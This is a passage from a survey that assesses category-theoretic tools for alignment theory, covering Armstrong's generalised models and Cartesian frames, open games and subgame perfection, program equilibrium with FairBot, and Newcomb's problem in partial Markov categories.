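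An arrow from one model to another is a relation $r$ between their environments. For every set $X$ of environments in the first model and every set $Y$ in the second, it must satisfy

$$Q_0(X) \le Q_1(r(X)), \qquad Q_1(Y) \le Q_0(r^{-1}(Y)),$$

where $r(X)$ contains everything that $r$ relates to some element of $X$, and $r^{-1}(Y)$ is the same in reverse. Armstrong pictures probability flowing along the relation. Suppose a coarse weather model gives "dry" 0.7 and "wet" 0.3, and a finer one gives sun 0.5, cloud 0.2, rain 0.2 and snow 0.1. Relating "dry" to sun and cloud, and "wet" to rain and snow, satisfies both conditions. If we take $X$ and $Y$ to be everything, the conditions also force the two models to have the same total weight.

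In June 2021 Armstrong proved that every such arrow has an underlying model. One can assign the related pairs weights that sum to $Q_0$ on one side and to $Q_1$ on the other. His proof needs no category theory and shifts weight along chains of related pairs until the sums match. The result is a finite case of a theorem that Volker Strassen published in 1965.

### Turning a frame into a model

Let a frame have rows $A$, columns $D$ and worlds $W$, and write $a \star d$ for the world that results from row $a$ and column $d$. Armstrong makes $A$, $D$ and $W$ into features. The environments of the new model are all triples $(a, d, w)$, including those where $w$ isn't the world that $a$ and $d$ produce. The weights tell these apart:

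$$Q(a, d, w) > 0 \iff a \star d = w.$$

Given $a$ and $d$, the world $a \star d$ then has conditional probability 1. For the umbrella agent who can't see the weather, four of the sixteen triples have positive weight, including (umbrella, rain, "umbrella and rain").

The two theories use some terms differently. An environment is a column in a frame but a whole triple in a generalised model. A "world" in a generalised model is any combination of feature values, even one the model doesn't cover.

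Armstrong turns a frame arrow, with $g$ acting on rows and $h$ running back on columns, into the relation

$$(a_0, d_0, w) \sim (a_1, d_1, w') \iff a_1 = g(a_0),\ d_0 = h(d_1),\ w = w'.$$

The matching condition on frame arrows, $a_0 \star h(d_1) = g(a_0) \star d_1$, ensures that $r$ relates triples of positive weight only to triples of positive weight.

Composition is also preserved. Suppose a second arrow $(g', h')$ goes from the second frame to a third. The composite relation links $(a_0, d_0, w)$ to $(a_2, d_2, w)$ exactly when some triple in the middle frame connects them. That triple can only be $(g(a_0), h'(d_2), w)$, and it connects them exactly when $a_2 = g'(g(a_0))$ and $d_0 = h(h'(d_2))$, which are the conditions for the composite frame arrow.

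Armstrong then takes the subcategory of generalised models of this form, keeping only the arrows that come from frame arrows and satisfy the two inequalities. The functor $\Phi$ from this subcategory to frames over $W$ recovers $\star$ from which weights are positive and discards their sizes.

### Which arrows have a counterpart

Armstrong claims that $\Phi$ is surjective on objects and arrows, meaning that every frame comes from some model and every frame arrow from some arrow between models. The claim about frames is right, because any positive weights on the fitting triples will do. For arrows, he starts from any model of the first frame and defines the weights for the second by

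$$Q_1(a_1, d_1, w) = \frac{Q_0(g^{-1}(a_1),\, h(d_1),\, w)}{n(d_1)},$$

where $g^{-1}(a_1)$ is the set of rows that $g$ sends to $a_1$, and $n(d_1)$ is the number of columns that $h$ sends to the same place as $d_1$. The weight of an old column is thus shared equally among the new columns that correspond to it.

The umbrella agents show that this doesn't always work. Under the frame arrow from the agent who can't see the weather to the one who can, no row of the first frame goes to "umbrella exactly when it rains", so the formula gives that policy weight zero in every column. But a model of the second frame must give it positive weight in both columns. Changing the formula doesn't help, because the second inequality bounds the policy's weight by the weight of the triples that $r$ relates to it, and there are none.

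For any frames with at least one row and one column, $g$ must reach every row of the second frame and $h$ must reach every column of the first. The general fact behind this, from Armstrong's *Generalised models: imperfect morphisms and informational entropy* (2021), is that a relation that adds new worlds of positive weight fails a condition that every arrow in the original sense meets.

Under this restriction, every arrow in the image of $\Phi$ connects two frames that are the same apart from duplicate rows and columns. Suppose $g$ sends rows $a$ and $a'$ to the same row. By the matching condition, $a \star h(d) = a' \star h(d)$ for every column $d$ of the second frame. Since $h$ is surjective onto the columns of the first, $a$ and $a'$ are duplicates. The same argument shows that $h$ merges only duplicate columns. Frame arrows in general can lead from a weaker agent to a stronger one, but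 those in the image of $\Phi$ only connect equally strong agents.

The failure arises because the inequalities treat the two models symmetrically. If $r$ satisfies them, so does $r$ reversed. A symmetric condition suits two descriptions of the same reality, like the two weather models, but not a comparison in which one agent can do more than the other.

Armstrong's July 2021 post also lists weaker conditions on relations, which he introduced because an old theory and its replacement rarely agree perfectly. They let more frame arrows through:

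| Condition on the relation | Frame arrows with a counterpart |
|---|---|
| Both inequalities, as in the original construction | Only those that add or merge duplicates |
| Every environment of positive weight in the first model has a related one of positive weight in the second | Those where $h$ reaches every column, so the agent may gain options but can't lose environments |
| None | All |

If we impose no condition, every arrow between two frames has exactly one counterpart between any model of the first and any model of the second, and $\Phi$ becomes an equivalence of categories (again for frames with at least one row and one column). But then the sizes of the weights have no effect, and the subcategory is only the category of frames with some extra data attached.

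With the original inequalities, $\Phi$ could not be an equivalence even if Armstrong's claim about arrows were true. An equivalence must match the arrows between every two models with the arrows between their frames. The four fitting triples of the first umbrella agent could each have weight 1/4, or one could have 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Both models give the same frame, because $\Phi$ discards the probabilities of rain and of the agent carrying an umbrella. But no arrow between the models corresponds to the frame's identity arrow, because that would require each triple to have the same weight in both.

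### Colours and bears

Armstrong illustrates the construction with an example from Garrabrant. An agent thinks about green or red and, independently, stays home or goes for a walk. The surroundings are either safe or contain bears. If the agent's thoughts count as part of the world, there are eight worlds. If they don't, there are four:

| | Safe | Bears | Safe, thoughts ignored | Bears, thoughts ignored |
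|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, home | $w_0$ | $w_1$ | $w_0$ | $w_1$ |
| Green, walk | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
| Red, home | $w_4$ | $w_5$ | $w_0$ | $w_1$ |
| Red, walk | $w_6$ | $w_7$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |

In a frame, the rows and worlds are just elements of sets. The definition doesn't record that "green, home" and "green, walk" share a colour, or that $w_0$ and $w_4$ differ only in a thought. Armstrong's features record both. The agent has the features colour and walk-or-home, and the surroundings have the feature safe-or-bears. The detailed worlds have a colour feature as well as the one that distinguishes the four coarse worlds, so ignoring thoughts means dropping the colour feature.

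In the coarse frame, the red rows duplicate the green ones. Garrabrant's equivalence lets us delete the red rows, which removes colour from the frame. But the generalised model still includes colour as a feature of the agent that has no counterpart in the world.

The change from eight worlds to four is also easier to describe with generalised models. Arrows between frames keep the set of worlds fixed, so in Garrabrant's theory this change is a functor from one category of frames to another. In Armstrong's theory it is an ordinary arrow, which relates each triple to the same triple with the thought removed from its world. If each fitting triple has weight 1/8, both inequalities hold. A second arrow merges the duplicate rows and leaves four fitting triples of weight 1/4. This helps someone who studies changes of world model, because a change in how finely we describe the world and a simplification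 of the agent's options become arrows in one category and can be composed.

The features have less influence than the example suggests. A frame arrow has to treat $A$, $D$ and $W$ separately, but it may mix colour and walking inside $A$ in any way the matrix permits. $\Phi$ would give the same frame if a single four-valued feature replaced the agent's two features. In his slides, Armstrong lists the poor integration of features into the categorical formalism as a weakness of generalised models.

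### Did any theorem travel?

Armstrong uses his construction to translate definitions, but not to transfer theorems in either direction. A few concepts from frames translate easily. For example, an agent can ensure a set $S$ of worlds exactly when some row $a$ satisfies $Q(S \mid a) = 1$. This holds for any choice of positive weights, because all of a row's weight lies in $S$ exactly when every world in the row does. We can use this to restate Garrabrant's theorem that no set is both observable and controllable, but the original proof is already a few lines about rows and columns.

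In the other direction, the best candidate is the theorem on underlying models. For an arrow that comes from frames, a row $a$ of the first frame and a column $d$ of the second determine each related pair of fitting triples. The underlying model therefore corresponds to a frame with the first agent's options, the second agent's environments, and entries $a \star h(d)$. But one can write down this intermediate frame directly for *any* frame arrow, including all those that $\Phi$ misses, so the theorem about weights adds nothing to it.

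Armstrong's later work on generalised models took a different direction. He defined a distance $L(r)$ as the smallest total change to the weights of two models that would make $r$ satisfy the inequalities. In *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, Armstrong (2021) proposes it as a measure of the severity of an ontology crisis, meaning how badly an agent's old categories fail when it adopts a new theory. The distance could in principle measure how far a missing frame arrow is from having a counterpart, but the result would depend on weights that the frames don't determine. For the two umbrella agents, one can make the distance arbitrarily small by giving the two additional policies very little weight.

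Armstrong's sequence *Generalised models* collects five posts, but not the one on Cartesian frames. Web searches found only one later use of the functor, in his own undated slides, which restate it without a new result. The searches may have missed a use in a technical paper.

*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022), by a category theorist, doesn't mention frames but gives a plausible reason why so little followed, which is that the choice of arrows is too unsettled to support theorems. A relation makes two worlds either compatible or not, while the models assign probabilities. The original arrows also exclude Bayesian updating, one of the most basic changes a model can undergo, because updating removes worlds that had positive weight. The paper suggests replacing relations with joint distributions whose marginals are the two models' distributions. This might suit model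 splintering better, but it wouldn't fix the functor, because by the theorem on underlying models, such a distribution exists on the related pairs exactly when the original inequalities hold.

The critique is still optimistic that theorems about a settled category could guarantee that a procedure for updating models works, or show that under certain conditions no procedure can be safe. Armstrong, however, wrote that he was "not fully sold" on category theory as a mathematical tool. When a commenter offered to study the category further, Armstrong replied that he would first try to resolve practical questions about splintering and then see whether the formalism helped. He did credit the categorical formulation with showing him how general relations could connect different models.

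The functor gets grade 2. Armstrong gives every Cartesian frame a corresponding generalised model, and the features in his models record distinctions that a frame's matrix leaves out. Nothing supports grade 3, and the functor is poorly suited to proving theorems about what agents can do because it covers only arrows between equally strong agents.

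## Open games and decision theory

Open games can express that a player would gain by changing her move, which Cartesian frames can't do because they contain no payoffs. In *Compositional Game Theory*, Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016) wanted to build large games from small ones, as programmers build software from modules. They found it somewhat surprising that this is possible, because a large game can behave in ways that its parts don't. For example, players who would defect in a single prisoner's dilemma can cooperate in equilibrium if they repeat it forever.

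### The parts of an open game

An open game $G: (X, S) \to (Y, R)$ consists of:

- a set $\Sigma_G$ of strategy profiles, each with a strategy for every player in the game;
- a play function $P_G: \Sigma_G \times X \to Y$, which turns a strategy profile and an observation into a move;
- a coplay function $C_G: \Sigma_G \times X \times R \to S$, which turns a strategy profile, an observation and a result into something the game passes back to whoever moved before;
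- a best-response relation $B_G(x, k)$ on $\Sigma_G$ for every context $(x, k)$, where $x$ is what has happened so far and $k: Y \to R$ gives the result of each possible move.

Ghani and colleagues explain coplay with an example in which you give a friend money to buy champagne. The money is your move and his observation. The bottle he hands back is the output of his coplay function, and your payoff depends on it. In a string diagram, observations and moves travel forwards along the wires and payoffs backwards. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) describes the backward wires as counterfactual reasoning about how the environment might react to a move.

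In a given context, a profile $\sigma$ is an equilibrium if it is a best response to itself. The basic building block is a decision, in which one player observes an element of $X$, picks an element of $Y$ and wants a high payoff. Her strategies are the functions from $X$ to $Y$, and $\sigma'$ is a best response exactly when $\sigma'(x)$ maximises $k$. This condition depends only on her strategy's value at the observation $x$ that she actually makes.

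Suppose $H$ follows $G$. A strategy profile of the composite $H \circ G$ is a pair $(\sigma, \tau)$. The play functions compose forwards and the coplay functions backwards. To judge the players in $G$, we hold $\tau$ fixed and work out what each of their moves would lead to:

$$k_\tau(y) = C_H(\tau,\, y,\, k(P_H(\tau, y))).$$

To judge the players in $H$, we hold $\sigma$ fixed and let it determine what they observe. Therefore

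$$(\sigma, \tau) \text{ is an equilibrium in } (x, k) \iff \begin{cases} \sigma \text{ is an equilibrium of } G \text{ in } (x,\, k_\tau), \\ \tau \text{ is an equilibrium of } H \text{ in } (P_G(\sigma, x),\, k). \end{cases}$$

Parallel composition $G_1 \otimes G_2$ represents simultaneous play. We judge $G_1$ in the context where $G_2$ plays its actual strategy $\sigma_2$ after observing $x_2$, so the players in $G_1$ face

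$$k_1(y_1) = \text{the first component of } k(y_1,\, P_{G_2}(\sigma_2, x_2)),$$

and we judge $G_2$ in the same way.

We cannot use the rule for equilibria to solve the parts separately and then combine the answers. The context for $G$ depends on $\tau$ and the context for $H$ depends on $\sigma$, so we still have to find $\sigma$ and $\tau$ together.

Ghani and colleagues state that open games form a symmetric monoidal category under these operations, if we treat games that differ only in the names of their strategies as the same. They also state that decisions in parallel have exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the corresponding simultaneous game. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their own strategy, and "pure" means without randomising.) A chain of decisions, in which each player sees all earlier moves, likewise has the Nash equilibria of the corresponding sequential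 game.

These theorems show that the new definitions agree with the old ones, and their proofs mostly unfold the definitions. In *Morphisms of open games*, Hedges (2017) calls his proof for simultaneous games "notably 'manual'". He also accepts as reasonable the common complaint that a string diagram alone gives no information about a game's equilibria, which still have to be calculated.

### An entry game and an empty threat

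A firm considers entering a market that another firm, the incumbent, already serves. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can either accommodate it, in which case the entrant gets 2 and the incumbent gets 1, or fight a price war, in which case each gets −1.

To model this as an open game, we compose the entrant's decision with the incumbent's, and let the incumbent observe the entrant's move. The theorem on sequential games expects the incumbent to have the same options after every move, so we also give it a choice after "out" that changes no payoff. Checking the composition rule for the four combinations that matter gives:

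| Entrant | Incumbent's plan if entered | Entrant's payoff from out / in | Test of the incumbent | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Fight | 0 / −1, so out is best | Observes "out" and gets 2 whatever it does | Yes |
| Out | Accommodate | 0 / 2, so out is not best | Observes "out" and gets 2 whatever it does | No |
| In | Fight | 0 / −1, so in is not best | Observes "in", and fighting gives −1 instead of 1 | No |
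| In | Accommodate | 0 / 2, so in is best | Observes "in", and accommodating gives 1 instead of −1 | Yes |

"Stay out, fight if entered" is therefore an equilibrium. The plan to fight is part of the entrant's context $k_\tau$ and makes entering worse for the entrant than staying out. But the rule evaluates the incumbent only at $P_G(\sigma, x)$, which is "out", so it does not test whether fighting would be sensible after entry.

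Game theorists call such a threat non-credible, because the incumbent would not want to carry it out. The usual remedy is Reinhard Selten's subgame perfect equilibrium, which *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) defines as a joint strategy that induces a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. After entry, the incumbent prefers 1 to −1, so only "enter, accommodate" is subgame perfect. Ordinary Nash equilibrium has the same problem, so open games don't create it. But game theorists ordinarily describe a game first and then choose a solution concept, whereas Hedges points out that the composition operators of open games build in Nash equilibrium.

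One could change the rule for $H \circ G$ to require $\tau$ to be optimal after every move available to the players in $G$. *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, 2017) gives this rule in its summary of the 2016 theory, and the rule removes the threat. However, Hedges reports that an earlier attempt to modify sequential composition for subgame perfection failed to give a symmetric monoidal category.

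A small example shows how the rule conflicts with string diagrams. Dan prefers to go left whatever Carla does, and Carla wants to go the same way as Dan. Neither sees the other's move. If we draw Carla's box before Dan's, her choice only has to be optimal against Dan's actual strategy, so both going left is an equilibrium. If we slide her box past his, her choice must be optimal after each of Dan's possible moves. No single choice is optimal after both, so the equilibrium disappears. Every monoidal category allows boxes on separate wires to slide past each other, so a diagram with this rule no longer determines a game.

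Ghani and colleagues also define an operator that turns a single game $H$ into a game $A \to H$. A strategy for $A \to H$ consists of one strategy for $H$ for each element of $A$, and it is optimal only if all of them are. If $A$ is {out, in} and $H$ is the incumbent's decision, the plan to fight is not optimal because it fails at "in". They use the operator to describe infinite repetition of a game by a universal property, without deciding in advance how players combine the payoffs from different rounds.

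Hedges instead keeps the original composition rule and looks at how an equilibrium is put together. He defines a state of an open game as a strategy profile and a continuation $k$ such that the profile is an equilibrium for every possible history. For a class of sequential games, he proves that the Nash equilibria are the states of the composite game, and that the subgame perfect equilibria are the states obtained by composing a state of each part. In a state of the incumbent's part, the incumbent's strategy has to be optimal after both "out" and "in", so the incumbent accommodates. The entrant then gets 0 by staying out and 2 by entering, so it enters. The equilibrium that relies on the empty threat is a state of the whole game, but we can't obtain it by composing states of the parts.

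This deserves grade 2. Hedges found a categorical counterpart for a concept Selten introduced in 1965, and the counterpart also applies to open games that are not ordinary games. Composing two states amounts to backward induction, which game theorists already used.

### Links to neighbouring theories

Open games grew partly out of selection functions, which Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva used to study sequential games. A selection function takes a context $k: X \to R$ and returns the moves that count as good. Maximising a payoff is one example. Another is

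$$\mathrm{fix}(k) = \{x : x = k(x)\},$$

which describes a player who wants her move to equal the result. In higher-order decision theory, Hedges, Oliva and others use selection functions to model such goals directly, for example in Keynes's beauty contest, where people try to vote for the winner.

Ghani and colleagues turn every selection function into an open game, and state that composing these games in parallel preserves the equilibria. This is grade 2, and the translation loses subgame perfection in sequential play. Escardó and Oliva's optimal strategies are subgame perfect equilibria when the players maximise payoffs, but the open-game composition gives only Nash equilibria.

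Translating extensive-form games, the trees in which game theorists usually draw sequential play, was harder. The original open games had no explicit players, as an example from the 2016 paper shows. The prisoner's dilemma has four strategy profiles, and both players defecting is the unique best response to each. In a second game, one person chooses a number from 1 to 4 and receives that number as payoff. This game also has four strategies, and 4 is the unique best response to each. As closed games, the two are equal in the 2016 category, although only the first is a dilemma. Ghani and colleagues note that a richer kind of category avoids the equality. The games are still isomorphic there, so any categorical statement true of one is true of the other.

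*Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (2021), by Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, extends open games with explicit players and operators for choosing between games. It then translates extensive-form games, including those with imperfect information, into open games, preserving their decision structure and equilibria. This result is a solid grade 2. One could use the translation to carry theorems about game trees over to open games, but game theorists would learn nothing new from it.

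The 2016 theory also excludes randomness. It can't solve matching pennies, where one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, because that game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. *Bayesian open games*, by Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, extends the theory to random environments, random choices and players who are unsure what game they are in. This extension is also grade 2, since Bayesian games and their equilibria already existed.

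The link to reinforcement learning goes through lenses, which are what remains of an open game when we fix a strategy and ignore best responses. A lens has a forward function and a backward function. Suppose a policy takes an agent from state $s$ to state $n(s)$ with reward $r(s)$. Let the forward function be $n$, and let the backward function turn a future value $v$ into $r(s) + \gamma v$, where $\gamma$ discounts the future. If we compose this lens with an estimate $k$ of how good each state is, we get the new estimate

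$$k'(s) = r(s) + \gamma\, k(n(s)).$$

This is the Bellman update for a fixed policy. Value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding good policies, repeats the update but takes the best action in each state. Optics generalise lenses so that the same composition also works when transitions are random. The description is elegant and might help organise software, but it is a restatement (grade 1). The usual proof that value iteration converges relies on discounting, which shrinks the errors in each round, not on how the updates compose.

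Recent work in categorical cybernetics, the field built around open games and similar models of control, extends the theory. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, develops approximate equilibria for selection functions and open games, and uses them to measure distances between games. Alignment theorists might find this useful because real AI systems seldom optimise exactly. Open games differ from the decision theories that alignment theorists discuss in how they relate one agent's choice to another's, which is a separate issue from approximation.

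### Choices that are not independent

Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in copies of the agent and in other people's predictions of it. Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses its whole policy in advance. Both theories apply to choices linked to something outside the agent. In an open game, by contrast, we find a player's best response by varying that player's strategy while holding everyone else's fixed.

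A prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program shows the conflict. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If we compose the two decisions in parallel, the first copy faces $k_1$, in which the second copy's move is fixed. Defecting gives 3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. A functional decision theorist replies that the copies can't give different outputs, so the program is choosing between 2 and 1 and should cooperate.

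Open games can represent this reasoning if we draw a different diagram, with one decision box whose output we copy into both places in the payoff function. The player then faces $k(y) = q_1(y, y)$, where $q_1$ is the first copy's payoff, and cooperation is the best response. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021) contains a similar construction. It separates decisions from the agents who make them and modifies the prisoner's dilemma so that one agent makes both decisions.

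But an agent with two decisions is not quite the same as two copies of a program. Suppose the payoff at both positions is 1 if the moves differ and 0 if they match. One agent making both decisions can choose different moves and get 1, while two copies with identical inputs can't. We need the copied wire to represent the copies.

The diagram makes the assumption about linked choices explicit, but the modeller has to decide that two processes compute the same thing before drawing the wire, and functional decision theorists most need help with that decision. Modelling the copies as separate games and composing them doesn't supply the link either, because both composition rules hold one copy fixed while varying the other. The definition of an open game puts no conditions on best responses, so we could represent the link by putting both agents into a single game and defining their best responses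 by hand, but this wouldn't explain the link.

Modelling updateless choice requires two changes, as the following example shows. Ana's neighbour lends her an umbrella in the rain only if he expects her to help with gardening in the sun. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely, the umbrella is worth 10 to her, and gardening has a payoff of −4. If she decides after seeing the sun, she refuses, because helping gives −4 and refusing gives 0. The first change is to move her decision to before the weather is known. She still refuses if we hold the neighbour's expectation fixed at "she will help", because refusing then gives an average of 5 and helping only 3. The second change is to add a wire that carries her policy to the neighbour. He now withholds the umbrella if her policy is to refuse, so refusing gives 0, helping gives 3, and she helps.

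The same change of wiring reverses the result of the entry game. If the entrant can read the incumbent's policy before it moves, and the incumbent can't depart from that policy, we should draw the incumbent's choice of policy first. The incumbent gets 2 by committing to fight, which keeps the entrant out, and 1 by committing to accommodate. So even in the subgame perfect outcome, the incumbent threatens to fight and the entrant stays out. Whether the threat is empty therefore depends on whether the incumbent can commit to it.

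### Programs that read each other

Searches of arXiv paired open games with program equilibrium or functional decision theory, and web searches paired them with alignment, updateless decision theory or open-source game theory. They found one text that discusses open games and at least one of these topics, but they were not exhaustive, so other work may exist. The CyberCat Institute, with which Hedges and Zahn are affiliated, takes some interest in the area, since its blog lists a December 2023 post called *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity*.

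The forum post *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* is about open-source games, in which each player delegates the move to a program and the programs can read each other's source code. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines a program equilibrium as an equilibrium between the designers of such programs. The standard example is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

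According to the post, the arrows of compositional game theory can't represent two agents who each condition their move on the other's. A wire can bend backwards but not forwards, and the post suggests that this rule exists to prevent such loops. The definition of an open game rules out a forward bend, which would be a game of type $(1, 1) \to (X, X)$, where 1 is a one-element set, whose output always equals a result it receives later. A play function takes only a strategy and an observation as inputs, so its output can't depend on the later result.

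The restriction turns out not to matter for program equilibrium if we model the designers instead of the programs. Each designer's move is then a whole program, and the payoff function runs the two programs against each other. With three programs, the row designer's payoffs are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
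| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 |

This is an ordinary simultaneous game, so we can build it from two decisions in parallel. In equilibrium, either both designers choose FairBot or both choose DefectBot. Both choosing FairBot remains an equilibrium even if we allow any program. FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent does, so if its proofs are sound, no program can get a payoff of 3 by defecting against it.

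Holding the other designer's strategy fixed causes no trouble here, because a fixed program can still react to a change in its opponent's source code. The obstacle therefore affects functional decision theory much more than program equilibrium. But this construction is only a restatement. The payoff function contains all the interesting logic, in particular the fact that two FairBots cooperate, and the composition rules contribute nothing to it. The post itself similarly suggests adding a module that predicts other programs by searching for proofs. Its sequel, *counterfactual mechanism networks*, composes agreements between programs into larger ones, such as trade treaties that depend on an earlier peace treaty, but does not use open games.

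*The algebra of predicting agents* (Bolt, Hedges and Winschel, 2018) comes closer to loops from the categorical side. Its strategic substitute for the missing forward bend is an agent whose goal is to predict a future value. The agent uses the selection function $\mathrm{fix}$, so it is in equilibrium when its forecast comes true. Two such agents who forecast each other are in equilibrium whenever they agree. If one wants to differ from the other, the game becomes matching pennies and has no pure equilibrium. The agents succeed by forecasting correctly, but unlike FairBot they don't know the other's move when they choose their own.

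*The game semantics of game theory* (2019) allows real loops. It replaces sets with ordered structures from the theory of computation, in which a value can be undefined because a program never finishes. Wires can then bend both ways, and an observation $h(y)$ may depend on the move $y$ that it informs. To find the move, one takes the least defined solution of

$$y = \sigma(h(y)).$$

Taking the least defined solution gives a sensible answer for programs that simulate each other. If each program runs the other and copies its move, then mutual cooperation, mutual defection and running forever all solve the equations. The least defined of these is running forever, which is what the programs would do. FairBots avoid this outcome by searching for proofs instead of simulating each other, a difference this method doesn't capture. A categorical account of FairBot would have to include provability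 in some way.

Research on open-source games has produced results by other means. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, test whether language models can play such games and report that they can reason about strategic code. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, from 2026, each player chooses a list of numerical parameters, and a fixed map turns all the players' parameters into their (possibly random) moves. For a class of two-player games, the paper derives an exact threshold at which selfish learning shifts from defection towards cooperation. One could draw this map as a box in a string diagram, like the payoff function for FairBot, but finding the threshold would still require the calculation inside the box.

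The searches found no concept or theorem that anyone has transferred from open games to these parts of alignment theory. The diagrams for copied programs, Ana and FairBot suggest that translated definitions would be easy to write. Transferring a theorem would take more work, because the existing theorems about composite games take the links between agents as given.

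## Newcomb's problem in string diagrams

In open games, the modeller has to supply any link between an agent's choice and someone else's prediction of it, and Newcomb's problem depends on such a link. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player sees a transparent box with \$1,000 in it and an opaque box, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. She knows that a predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

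An evidential decision theorist asks how much money the player should expect, given the news that she has made a particular choice:

$$\text{one box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{two boxes: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

So the evidential theorist takes one box. A causal decision theorist asks what each choice would cause. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. If it is full with probability $q$, one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ and two boxes are worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000$, so two boxes are better by \$1,000 whatever $q$ is. A friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise taking both. The evidential theorist replies that people who follow this advice usually get \$1,000.

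Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, look for a minimal mathematical framework for stating problems like Newcomb's and solving them with evidential decision theory.

### Copying, discarding and checking

The string-diagram treatment of Newcomb's problem starts from Markov categories, which are symmetric monoidal categories whose arrows behave like random processes. Every wire has an operation that copies it and one that discards it. Running a process and discarding its output must equal discarding its input. The corresponding equation for copying fails for most random processes. If we toss a fair coin once and copy the result, we get two equal results, but if we toss it twice, the results differ half the time. Processes that satisfy the copying equation are called deterministic.

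Di Lavore and Román also require conditionals, although other category theorists use the term "Markov category" without this requirement. A process with two outputs must split into one that produces the first output and one that produces the second from the input and the first. For finite probabilities this is the familiar rule

$$P(y, z \mid x) = P(y \mid x)\, P(z \mid x, y).$$

A Markov category cannot represent observations. Its discarding equation requires probabilities to add up to 1, but an observation eliminates some possibilities and leaves a smaller total. Di Lavore and Román therefore drop this equation and call the result a partial Markov category. Its processes can fail, and the missing probability is the probability of failure.

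They then add a comparator, which takes two wires of the same type, passes the value on if the two values are equal, and fails otherwise. One of its axioms is that copying a wire and comparing the copies changes nothing. To observe that a variable has the value $v$, we copy its wire and compare one copy with $v$. We then normalise by dividing the remaining weights by their total.

### The calculation as a diagram

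The diagram for Newcomb's problem has a box for the prediction and a box for the choice. Neither has inputs, and each produces "one box" or "two boxes" with probability 1/2. We copy both output wires, send one copy of each to the payoff box, and check that the other two copies agree, which makes the predictor perfect.

For an imperfect one, we can use a method from Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, who treat a predictor with 80% accuracy. A noisy check multiplies the weight of each matching pair by the accuracy and the weight of each mismatched pair by the error rate. With 99% accuracy the weights are:

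| Prediction, choice | Start | After the noisy check | After observing "one box" | After observing "two boxes" | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, one | 0.25 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0 | \$1,000,000 |
| Two, one | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 | \$0 |
| One, two | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 | \$1,001,000 |
| Two, two | 0.25 | 0.2475 | 0 | 0.2475 | \$1,000 |
| Total | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |

Dividing the two observation columns by 0.25 gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and so the same \$990,000 and \$11,000 as before.

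Di Lavore and Román show that one can always simplify the last step by redrawing the diagram. Because the observed action is a fixed value, comparing one copy of the choice with it is equivalent to feeding that value into the payoff box and multiplying by its probability. The comparator disappears, leaving only ordinary conditional probabilities.

The table depends on two choices about the starting weights. If the prediction box began with 90% on "two boxes", the same noisy check would leave the predictor right about only 92% of one-boxers. If the player were certain to take one box, observing "two boxes" would leave a total weight of 0, which we can't normalise. The evidential value of an action is therefore undefined for an agent who is sure not to take it.

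### Bayes' theorem and two rules of updating

The general results concern updating more than decisions. Let $\sigma$ be a prior on $X$ and $c: X \to Y$ a process whose output we observe to be $y$. For finite probabilities, Bayes' theorem says that

$$\sigma(x)\, c(y \mid x) = P(y)\, P(x \mid y).$$

The left side comes from running $\sigma$, copying the result, sending one copy through $c$ and checking that the output is $y$. The right side is the reversed process from $Y$ to $X$, evaluated at $y$ and multiplied by the probability of $y$. Di Lavore and Román prove by redrawing diagrams that this equation holds in every partial Markov category with comparators, for every deterministic $y$. The general theorem was new. It also applies to relations, where it gives only the unsurprising fact that seeing $y$ rules out every cause that can't produce $y$.

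Di Lavore and Román also define two rules for updating on uncertain evidence, one due to Judea Pearl and the other to Richard Jeffrey. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 10% and then receives evidence with the numbers 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for no rain. Under Pearl's rule these numbers are likelihoods, so the new probability of rain is $0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18)$, or about 31%. Under Jeffrey's rule they are the new probabilities, so the new probability of rain is 80%. The two rules agree when the evidence is certain. Bart Jacobs proved this for finite distributions in 2019, and Di Lavore and Román extended it to all partial Markov categories with comparators.

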